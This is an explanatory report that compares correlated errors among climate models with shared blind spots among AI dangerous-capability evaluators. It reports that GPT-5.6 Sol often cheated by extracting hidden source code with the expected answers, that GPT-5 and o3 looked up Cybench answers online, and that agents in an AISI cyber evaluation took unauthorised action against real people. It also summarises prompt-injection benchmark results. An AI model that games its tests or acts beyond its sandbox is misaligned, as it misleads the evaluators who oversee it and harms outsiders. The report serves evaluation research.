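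Centres could also unintentionally make the method less reliable. Absolute temperature separates climate models well partly because few centres have tried hard to match it to observations. If more do, unrelated climate models will start to look related. Merrifield and colleagues chose maps that start in 1905 partly so that later rounds could use the same measure. Using it again would show whether CMIP7 repeats the pattern of CMIP6.

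Both methods show that a climate model's institution is a poor guide to which others it resembles. Models from different countries can be near-copies, while GFDL-CM3, from an American government laboratory, resembles other centres' models more than two from its own laboratory. Allowing one entry per institution would therefore exclude distinct models in some cases and count the same code several times in others.

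### One vote per family

Shared code matters in practice if it changes results that people use. Researchers have looked mainly at whether it affects climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its preindustrial level and stayed there. Calculating this directly takes thousands of simulated years, so modellers usually quadruple the carbon dioxide at once, simulate about 150 years and estimate the sensitivity from the result.

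CMIP6 attracted attention because many of its climate models were more sensitive than their predecessors. In Merrifield and colleagues' data, 17 of the 37 CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 4°C, compared with 5 of the 29 in CMIP5. Better physics might explain the increase, but if the most sensitive climate models also had the most relatives, some of it would come from counting the same work repeatedly.

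Studies normally weight every named climate model equally, but Merrifield and colleagues gave each family of models the same weight as a single model. They kept every model without a family, picked one member of each family at random, and calculated the median and spread of the resulting set. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results.

The CMIP6 median fell by 0.43°C, from 3.87°C to 3.44°C. The middle half of the estimates moved from 3.0–4.72°C to 2.85–4.29°C. In CMIP5, the same procedure lowered the median by only 0.11°C. Kinship between models therefore accounted for more than 60%, but not all, of the gap between the medians of the two rounds.

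Duplicates hardly affected the median in CMIP5, whereas the change in CMIP6 was large. CMIP5 had eight families, one more than CMIP6, but they were smaller and their members happened to be spread across the range of estimates. Merrifield and colleagues conclude that the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, which did not explicitly consider dependence, had taken a reasonable approach. Shared code distorts a summary only when the copies cluster on one side of it, which can't be determined from the number of copies alone.

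Kuma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by weighting models according to their ancestry, using two methods. If climate model A gave rise to B and C, C later gave rise to D and E, and all five are included in the average, family weighting gives each model a fifth of the family's weight. Ancestry weighting divides the weight at every branch, so A and B get a third each, while C, D and E get a ninth each. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that, in the published paper, either method lowered the average CMIP6 sensitivity by about 0.25°C and made a negligible difference to CMIP5.

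The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because one is a median over families defined by output and the other is an average over families defined by code. But the studies agree on the direction and on the contrast between the two rounds, which is better evidence than either would be alone. They use overlapping sets of climate models, so their results are not fully independent.

A family's size was a poor predictor of its influence. All six climate models in the HadAM family had above-average sensitivity, and together with about six from the CCM family they accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity in CMIP6. The CCM family as a whole, with 17 climate models, and the ECMWF family, with 14, were spread fairly evenly around the average. A small family can therefore distort the overall results more than a large, varied one if its models all differ from the average in the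 same direction.

### When relatives are right to agree

A lower median is not necessarily more accurate. Merrifield and colleagues stress that limiting a family to one vote implies no judgement about the quality of its members. Several centres may have built on a particular climate model, or kept its design, because it was the best available. In that case, Kuma and colleagues warn, reducing the weight of its descendants would discard sound judgement along with the duplication.

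An earlier version of the weighting method that Merrifield and colleagues refined used the same variables to judge a climate model's accuracy and its independence. As climate models improved, they would agree more closely on those variables, so the method could have counted accurate models as less independent and penalised them. Its developers responded by judging independence on separate variables.

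Comparing climate models' errors instead of their results avoids some of the difficulty, since a successful design does not explain why two models go wrong in the same places. In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation simulated*, Brands mapped the errors of CMIP5 and CMIP6 models in how often different weather patterns occur, then measured how closely the maps matched. Models with similar atmospheric components tended to have similar error maps, and how closely the maps matched was almost unrelated to how well the models performed. Some models with nominally different atmospheric components also had matching errors, so shared code cannot be the only cause.

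Evidence from outside the ensemble can help show whether a shared result is wrong. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence instead of averaging climate models, and several CMIP6 models were well above its range. The extra high-sensitivity relatives therefore probably pulled the CMIP6 average in the wrong direction. But two of the most sensitive models, Canada's CanESM5 and E3SM-1-1, had no close relatives by output. Both exceeded 5°C, and weighting each family equally left the top of the CMIP6 range almost unchanged.

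## Why agreement among related sources overstates certainty

Related climate models biased the CMIP6 average. Even when the average of related sources is about right, anyone who treats those sources as independent will be too sure of the result. The degree of overconfidence depends on how closely the sources' errors are related.

### The average of related sources

Suppose n evaluators each estimate how much an AI model raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. Each estimate has some error, and over many such tests the errors average zero. Let s² be the variance of each evaluator's error (the average of its square) and r the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. If r is 0, one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, their errors are identical.

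To get the variance of the average, add up every entry in an n-by-n table of variances and covariances, then divide by n². The table contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², so

variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] ÷ n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/n, which approaches zero as evaluators join. If r is above zero, only the (1 − r)/n part shrinks, so the variance never falls below r·s², however many evaluators join.

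The effective number is the number of independent evaluators whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A hundred would provide slightly less than two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Upper limit |
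|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of evaluators can rise even as their average becomes less reliable. Suppose the ten evaluators became careless, each in their own way, and the variance of each one's error doubled. The correlation would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and the effective number would rise from 1.8 to 3.1, but the variance of their average would rise too, from 0.55 to 0.65 times the original s². Variety helps only if it removes some of the error the evaluators share.

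### Five suites and one blind spot

Many evaluations test a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI model can write working attack code. As an illustration, suppose that five suites each miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same danger only 0.2⁵ of the time, or once in 3,125 cases.

Suppose that all five suites miss the same 10% of dangers, perhaps because every suite relies on written questions. To keep each suite's overall miss rate at 20%, each must miss about 11% of the other dangers, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. If the suites miss those other dangers independently, the chance that all five miss a danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, or almost exactly 10%. That is more than 300 times the figure for fully independent suites, and adding a hundred more suites with the same blind spot would not bring it below 10%.

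An auditor who checked the suites one at a time would find the same 20% miss rate whether the suites were independent or had the same blind spot. But once one suite has missed a danger, the chance that a second suite also misses it is 20% if the two are independent and 56% if they have the same blind spot.

Suppose that one AI model in ten has the dangerous ability and that the suites never raise false alarms. One clean result lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 10% to 2.2%. Five clean results from independent suites lower it to 0.004%, but five from suites with the shared blind spot lower it only to 1.1%. The four extra suites halve the remaining risk, but a regulator who assumed independence would think they had almost eliminated it.

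The correlation between pairs of suites, 0.44 in this example, doesn't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose there is no absolute blind spot, and dangers range gradually from easy to hard to detect. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard statistical curve, with the same miss rate and correlation, five suites would all miss about 5% of dangers and twenty would all miss about 1%. More suites of the same kind can therefore help with dangers that are merely hard to detect, but not with those that none of the suites can detect.

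### How many climate models CMIP3 really contained

Climate scientists can compare this arithmetic with data, because they can measure each climate model's errors against observations. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, used CMIP3, the set of climate models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. They averaged the surface temperatures from larger and larger groups of models and compared each average with observed temperatures for 1980 to 1999.

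Adding climate models improved the average considerably up to about five and hardly at all after ten. With 22 climate models, the average's error was two to three times what it would have been if their errors were independent. Knutti and colleagues calculate that about half of a single climate model's typical error would remain even after averaging infinitely many models of the same quality. Half the error is a quarter of the variance, so by the formula above the correlation was about 0.25, and the 22 climate models were equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent ones.

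Averaging climate models also reduced the largest errors proportionally less than the smaller ones. Knutti and colleagues attribute this to processes that many models misrepresent in similar ways. If AI evaluations follow the same pattern, agreement among them would be least informative about the biggest mistakes, though nobody seems to have checked.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 CMIP3 climate models across 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind. They mapped where each model departed from observations between 1979 and 1999, then measured how closely the maps matched. For most quantities, the average correlation between pairs of models was between 0.2 and 0.6. Much of this similarity came from an error pattern common to the whole ensemble, so they removed that pattern to see whether any similarity was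 left.

Pennell and Reichler estimated that, in the northern hemisphere, 24 climate models were equivalent to about 9 independent models by one method and 7.5 by another. Adding one more model would have increased the information in the ensemble by only 1 to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if all the models had been independent. When Pennell and Reichler restored the error common to all the models, which they had earlier removed, the second method's estimate fell from 7.5 to between 3 and 4.

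These figures are not calculated the same way as the ones for averages. The method that gave 7.5 is equivalent to dividing n² by the sum of the squares of all the correlations in the n-by-n table. It treats two climate models with opposite errors as related, although their errors would cancel in an average. It would also count ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 as 3.1, while the calculation for averages gives 1.8, so an effective number means little unless its author also gives the formula.

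Near-duplicate models explained surprisingly little of the similarity in climate models' errors. When Pennell and Reichler left out six models that came from the same centre as another or shared code with it, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. They suggest that climate models have common errors partly because their builders choose similar grids, numerical methods and simplified formulas. However, they measured errors in simulating the present climate, and models that share those errors may not share errors in predicting the future climate.

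Annan and Hargreaves (2017) point out in *On the meaning of independence in climate science* that if "eight effective climate models" is taken literally, all eight would fall on the same side of the truth only once in 128 times, because each independent estimate would have an even chance of being too high or too low. The CMIP3 range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then contain the true value with 99% confidence. They find this unrealistic, given the limitations common to all climate models. The figure of eight also leaves out the error shared by the whole ensemble, which is the error most likely to put every model on the same side of the truth.

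### Two readings of an ensemble

Part of the difficulty is deciding how independent climate models should behave. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) compares two answers that a 2010 IPCC meeting distinguished.

The "truth plus error" interpretation treats each climate model as the real climate plus an error of its own. If those errors are independent, the average approaches the truth as more climate models are added. Annan and Hargreaves calculate that 19 CMIP3 climate models would then put climate sensitivity at 3.2°C, give or take 0.3°C, with 95% confidence. Scientists could make the estimate as precise as they liked by building more climate models, without learning anything new about the climate. The correlated errors in CMIP3 rule out this interpretation for the ensemble as it stands. The blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*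 (2010) adds the simpler objection that nobody has a way to build climate models that scatter evenly around the truth, because nobody knows the truth beforehand.

On the other reading, the real climate and the climate models are all draws from one distribution. As climate models are added, their average approaches the centre of that distribution, but the real climate, like any single climate model, may lie some way from it. More climate models therefore give a better picture of the range of possibilities, but not an ever more exact answer. If 19 climate models and the real climate are 20 draws, each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The real value then has a 10% chance of falling outside the climate models' range, so 2.1 to 4.4°C would be a 90% range for climate sensitivity. That is nearly four times as wide as the range the truth-plus-error reading gives for the same climate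 models.

The one-distribution reading also changes how much correlation to expect between climate models' errors. Suppose each climate model and the real climate differ from the centre of the distribution by independent random amounts, each with variance v. A model's error is its own departure minus the real climate's, so its variance is v + v, or 2v. Any two models' errors both include the real climate's departure, so their covariance is v. Their correlation is therefore v ÷ 2v, or 0.5, even though the models are independent of each other.

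Abramowitz and colleagues explain that the correlation to expect between independent climate models' errors depends on the question. A perfect model should reproduce an average over a long, stable period, so zero correlation is a reasonable expectation there. It could not reproduce the temperature of each individual year, because the climate fluctuates chaotically, with timing that depends on its starting state. Every model will miss the fluctuations that actually occurred, so all the models' errors will include them.

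A correlation of 0.5 can therefore arise with or without copying. Ten climate models with code copied from one another and ten with independently written code could both have an effective number of 1.8. The average of either group would be an equally limited estimate of what happened, but only the group with copied code would improve if the copying were removed.

AI evaluators could run into the same problem if they check their results against an imperfect reference. Suppose several teams compare their written biology tests with one laboratory trial of novices. The trial's result depends partly on chance, and this chance error enters every comparison. If the chance error is as large as each team's own error, the teams' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5 even if the teams work independently. This is an inference from the climate case, but the arithmetic is the same.

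### Whether agreement can confirm a claim

Philosophers call a result robust if several different models produce it. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for trusting such results, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies the world and is therefore false in some respects. But if models with different simplifications reach the same result, the simplifications probably did not cause it.

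Climate scientists often treat agreement between climate models as a reason for confidence. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton found 118 articles in six leading climate journals since 1990 that did so. They object that this argument works only if the models are independent, and that the literature had hardly examined whether they are. Very similar models are likely to agree, so their agreement adds little reason for confidence.

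Choosing climate models for their skill at a particular task can make the problem worse. Pirtle and colleagues describe one study that selected six models for their skill in reproducing South Asian monsoon rain, and another that selected six for Arctic sea ice. Only one model was in both groups. Presumably the members of each group had something in common that suited them to their task, which is a reason to doubt that their agreement was independent. Pirtle and colleagues don't offer a measure of independence and suspect that no single measure would suit every case.

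In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considers whether agreement among climate models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. Parker finds that agreement among the models of the time does none of these for interesting predictions about future climate, at least by the arguments the article examines. The predictions may still be right, but scientists would need some other reason to believe them.

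The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defends a different use of agreement, one that does not depend on the sources being independent. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Lloyd (2014) accepts that many climate models are variants of others and lack the independence that the usual argument from agreement requires. In a standard example of that argument, the physicist Jean Perrin used thirteen distinct methods to find Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance.

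Lloyd starts with the equations that the climate models share, which describe how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. The models differ in their other assumptions, and scientists have separate evidence for many of these. Lloyd argues that if the whole group also reproduces past warming correctly, this supports the shared equations and the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming. Lloyd cites, for example, 58 simulations from 14 climate models, all of which show the rise in temperature in the late twentieth century.

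This is a good reply to anyone who thinks shared structure always makes agreement worthless, but it doesn't contradict Parker. Lloyd is explaining warming that has already happened, whereas Parker is asking about predictions. Lloyd's argument also depends on evidence from outside the ensemble, including temperature records and tests of the individual assumptions. Without that evidence, the agreement would support the explanation much less.

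In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that critics are wrong to blame the climate models, and that agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. This also applies to AI evaluation, where five reports can agree that an AI model failed every task without ruling out poor testing as the cause.

Lloyd's argument would be easiest to apply to AI evaluations that find a danger. Suppose several teams use different tasks, each separately shown to predict laboratory performance well, and all find that an AI model can correct a novice's mistakes. Their agreement would be evidence that the model has this ability, even if they all used the same software. Results that show no danger are harder to support in this way, because evaluators can rarely check afterwards whether a danger was there.

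### What carries over to AI tests

The formulas apply to AI evaluators as much as to climate models, but the figures are specific to climate models. A correlation of 0.25 between errors in surface temperature cannot be used to estimate how often two laboratories will overlook the same cyber attack.

Correlation doesn't make any one evaluator less accurate, and a government may have good reasons to recommend the most accurate suite available. A common suite can also make some comparisons more reliable. If it underestimates every AI model's capabilities by the same amount, it will still rank the models correctly. But the same error could make every model look safe against a fixed danger threshold.

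A second evaluator adds less evidence when its results are correlated with the first's. At a correlation of 1 it adds none, and a developer could collect five reassuring reports that contain only as much evidence as one. Correlation matters most when no suite finds a dangerous ability, because if one suite does demonstrate such an ability, that finding holds whether or not the other suites are related to it.

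This also affects which evaluator to add next. In the earlier example, five suites with a shared blind spot all missed the same 10% of dangers. A sixth suite of the same kind would barely reduce that figure. A cruder test that misses 40% of dangers, twice as many as any of the five, would cut it to 4%, provided its misses were independent of theirs.

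## What today's AI evaluators share

AI evaluators increasingly use the same software, which makes them more likely to miss the same dangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its evaluation framework, Inspect, as free software in May 2024. Two independent evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, have since replaced their own frameworks with it.

### How Inspect spread

Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, having run tens of thousands of test samples in a framework built for its own needs. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives arguments for and against the switch. A common framework saves teams from each solving the same problems, such as how to isolate AI agents securely. It also makes tests easier to share, and Apollo had found it painful to convert its own for partners. But Apollo would have less control over the design, less specialised code and a longer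 wait for new features. Converting old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same, and hoped the rest of the field would adopt it. Apollo's list of drawbacks omitted the risk that evaluators using the same code would make the same mistakes. Apollo said it switched because of the software's features and responsive developers, but it is unclear whether government backing also encouraged evaluators to converge.

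METR built the *Vivaria* framework in 2023, but its documentation now advises new projects to use Inspect instead. The two once differed in ways that could affect elicitation. According to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), Vivaria had built-in support for agents that propose several next actions and use an AI model to choose one, which Inspect lacked at the time. Inspect was better suited to simple question-and-answer tests. Users can add missing techniques to either framework, but they will probably use built-in ones more often.

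METR has since built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. AISI reports that other, unnamed government institutions have also adopted Inspect, and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code. Inspect's spread resembles that of the American CCM climate model family, whose source code was also public.

The software is still changing quickly. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 versions between 6 and 31 October 2026. One update corrected two built-in scorers that gave full marks whenever Inspect's text clean-up reduced the correct answer to nothing. Another fixed a fault in compaction, the process by which Inspect replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so the AI model can keep working. Inspect had counted some text twice with OpenAI's reasoning models and started summarising too early.

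An early summary could make an agent lose useful details, and every team using compaction with the affected versions would have had the same problem. The effect on published scores is unknown. Sharing software also helps here, because one correction reaches every user who updates.

### The framework and the library

Inspect's companion project, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made tests. AISI announced it in November 2024, and by June 2026 it contained more than 200. An organisation can use Inspect without running any of these tests.

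AISI leads the development of Inspect. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, created Inspect Evals with AISI and Canada's Vector Institute, and as of 2025 maintained it with AISI funding. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers convert published tests to run in Inspect. The maintainers favour tests that are well cited, come from credible sources and have existing results for comparison. They also try to fill gaps in coverage, but the other criteria probably favour tests that are already popular.

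Volunteers check each conversion by comparing its results with the original's, and investigate differences of more than 5%. To save money, they often check only 10–20% of the questions. The comparison catches mistakes in the conversion but not flaws in the original test, which a faithful copy will reproduce. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that central libraries could create "evaluation monocultures" and spread errors to everyone who uses them.

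They also chose not to tailor prompts or tools to each AI model, so that comparisons would be consistent. That suits a library of standard tests, but not trying to find a model's full ability.

### METR's change of framework

METR's move to Inspect offers rare evidence of how much a framework affects results. METR reports many of its results as a time horizon, which measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed at half the tasks that take a person one hour. METR stresses that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can work, since the model usually finishes much faster. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks.

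To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to an AI model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the AI model should succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which both changed the tasks and replaced the Vivaria framework with Inspect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest.

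METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before and published before-and-after figures for seven of them. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for five newer models rose by between 7% and 55%. Most of the changes were within the original margins of error, though one GPT-4 version fell just below its old range. The new method also made progress look faster, with the time horizon of the leading models doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days under the old method.

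METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. To check, it ran some AI models on the same tasks in both frameworks. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| AI model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
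| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not reported | 320 |

For o3, changing the tasks within Vivaria added 22 minutes, and then changing the framework added only three. On the old tasks, though, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, the prompts and code that guide an agent from step to step, helped them perform slightly better. The comparison therefore separates the framework's effect from the tasks' effect, but not from the scaffold's, because the scaffold changed with the framework.

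METR ran its own tasks in both frameworks, which shows how much scores change when the software changes. That test can't show whether a shared framework creates a monoculture. Finding out whether METR's errors now resemble those of other Inspect users would require a comparison between organisations.

### Scoring, statistics and computing budgets

Some choices, such as how to score cheating, affected results more than the framework did. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

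Other evaluators face the same choice. AISI's *Blog* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Two evaluators could use the same framework and tasks, examine the same runs and still publish figures that differ by a factor of more than 20.

Statistical choices also affect the results. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting included a penalty on steep curves, which METR now regards as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR also tried altering the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks, where METR has little data to correct it.

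The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR thinks the drop more likely shows how much a few tasks can affect the result than that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The computing budget, which limits how long an AI model can work on a task, may be the most important setting in dangerous-capability evaluations. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60%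 steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

AISI and the security firm Irregular had found a similar effect earlier in 2026 using separate, private cyber tasks. AISI measured its budget in tokens and Irregular in turns, the steps an agent takes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent AI models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets had rarely changed results before November 2025, so the usual limits were reasonable then.

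This may be the closest AI evaluation has come to a documented shared blind spot. Even without a common framework or an official suite, evaluators with different tasks, and perhaps different software, could all have underestimated the same AI models because small budgets had become customary. Pennell and Reichler suspected something similar in climate science, where removing near-duplicate climate models hardly reduced the similarity of the remaining models' errors. But the effect doesn't extend to every kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every AI model stopped improving within its usual budget.

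A single run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the cost of one run was probably not the main obstacle to finding the problem. But evaluators need many tasks and repeated attempts, so the total cost can still be large.

Larger budgets can also make evaluators depend more on their framework. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's results, used Inspect's default compaction method for long runs. Other teams that keep the default will summarise an agent's work in the same way, even if they choose different tasks and budgets.

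### Similar designs, contradictory results

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 published benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 and found both common practices and sharp disagreements. Most of the benchmarks measure whether agents behave safely, not whether they have a dangerous ability, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations.

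Li and colleagues classify 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that agents use real or simulated tools in an isolated environment. Four run real tools in software containers, one uses live systems, and one uses an AI model to simulate the tools. Twenty-eight benchmarks use fixed rules for scoring, and 26 limit agents to a fixed set of tools. None of the 40 focuses mainly on whether agents behave consistently when a task is reworded or something goes wrong partway through.

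Evaluators have good reasons to isolate agents in sandboxes. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. But sandboxes could bias many results in the same direction. Li and colleagues report that agents tend to show more unsafe behaviour in more realistic benchmarks, although these benchmarks also differ in their tasks and the models they test.

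Li and colleagues ranked 12 AI models by safety on each of four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated ones. W was 0.10, so they found no evidence of agreement (p = 0.94).

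Low agreement between these rankings does not show that the benchmarks' errors are independent. The benchmarks cover different risks, and an AI model that refuses harmful requests may still follow hidden instructions. InjecAgent also barely ranks the AI models, because ten of the twelve scored zero.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are a more useful pair to compare because they test the same risk. They also fall into the same category on four of the six design features that Li and colleagues recorded, including the scoring method and the kind of tools. Yet attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to real vulnerability because results were similar across its simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake common to all the workplaces would also produce similar results, so the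 contrast needs an independent check. If the contrast holds up, similar test designs can still lead to opposite conclusions.

### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators with different tasks and software can still share errors if they use AI models to grade answers. In the most direct tests of this, researchers ask AI models to judge questions with known answers. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better response in each pair. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

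Those three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, by the effective-number formula for averages. Ten judges based on five smaller, openly available AI models made less correlated errors (0.21) and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading AI models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

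Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for each question's difficulty, measured by how the smaller AI models did on it, and the correlation between the leading models barely changed. This partly answers Jo and colleagues' concern about mistaking hard questions for shared errors, though questions that are hard only for leading models could still explain some of the correlation.

Mixing strong and weak judges increased the effective number, but its effect on accuracy varied. On one dataset, a majority vote of 11 mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest. On a safety dataset, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the three strongest 68.0%. An evaluator would therefore have to check a panel against known answers before trusting it.

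Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Their tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was hardly more accurate than the best single judge.

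Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagreed on, so some of these "errors" may be defensible minority opinions. An imperfect reference can make independent judges' errors look related, as in the earlier case of tests compared with a single laboratory trial. Kohli calculated that question difficulty explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on that set, but a difficulty measure based on human disagreement may miss some of what makes a question hard for AI models.

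AI evaluators may share errors even when they are different kinds of systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", a different type of AI judge. The study could not establish whether the cause was training, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

Any errors that AI judges share matter most for written answers, such as laboratory plans, which are hard to score with fixed rules. In cyber tasks, software can often check whether an agent obtained a secret file. In Li and colleagues' review, only 7 of the 40 benchmarks relied on AI judges alone, and 4 combined them with other methods. None of the three studies of AI judges tested how they grade dangerous-capability evaluations, so the size of any shared error there is unknown.

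### Which layers overlap

Evaluators can also share a supplier of tasks. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that builds biology evaluations, announced in February 2026 that it would develop them for the EU's AI Office. It already had a contract for similar work with CAISI, the American government's testing centre. It is not known whether SecureBio will reuse any tasks, but the same specialists could overlook the same biological danger in both sets of evaluations.

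SecureBio belongs to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models and benchmarks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and will assess leading AI models. Nemesys Insights, another member, also worked on Amazon's evaluation framework for attacks of these kinds and on Reflection's influenza study. The same specialists are thus helping both developers and a regulator.

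The contract is part of a €9.08 million tender, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* says has six parts, five of them for particular risks. Contractors must bring in existing evaluation tools and develop new ones that are private to the Commission, according to the notice on AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. The private tools could add variety if their designers don't simply rework familiar tests.

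Public tasks are another source of overlap. CAISI tested the Chinese AI model Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, a set of 40 cyber challenges that is also in Inspect Evals. In separate tests, CAISI caught GPT-5 finding Cybench answers online three times and o3 once. Any evaluator that runs Cybench with internet access could have the same problem. CAISI reports that it used private tasks as well as public ones when it tested a later model, Kimi K3, jointly with AISI.

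The table compares the main evaluators. "Unknown" means that their cited reports and announcements leave the point open.

| Evaluator | Framework | Task sources | AI models as graders | Funders | Access from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Inspect | Own private tasks and public benchmarks | Used to stop repetitive runs; otherwise unknown | UK government | Voluntary cooperation with several developers |
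| CAISI | Unknown | Public and private benchmarks; contract with SecureBio | Unknown | US government | Voluntary agreements; some tests with safeguards off |
| EU AI Office contractors | Unknown | New private tools and existing ones | Unknown | European Commission | Unknown |
| METR | Inspect | Own tasks, about 85% of them private | Unknown | Unknown | Confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, which reviews reports |
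| Apollo Research | Inspect | Own tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio | Unknown | Own biology tests | Unknown | CAISI and EU contracts; others unknown | Unknown |
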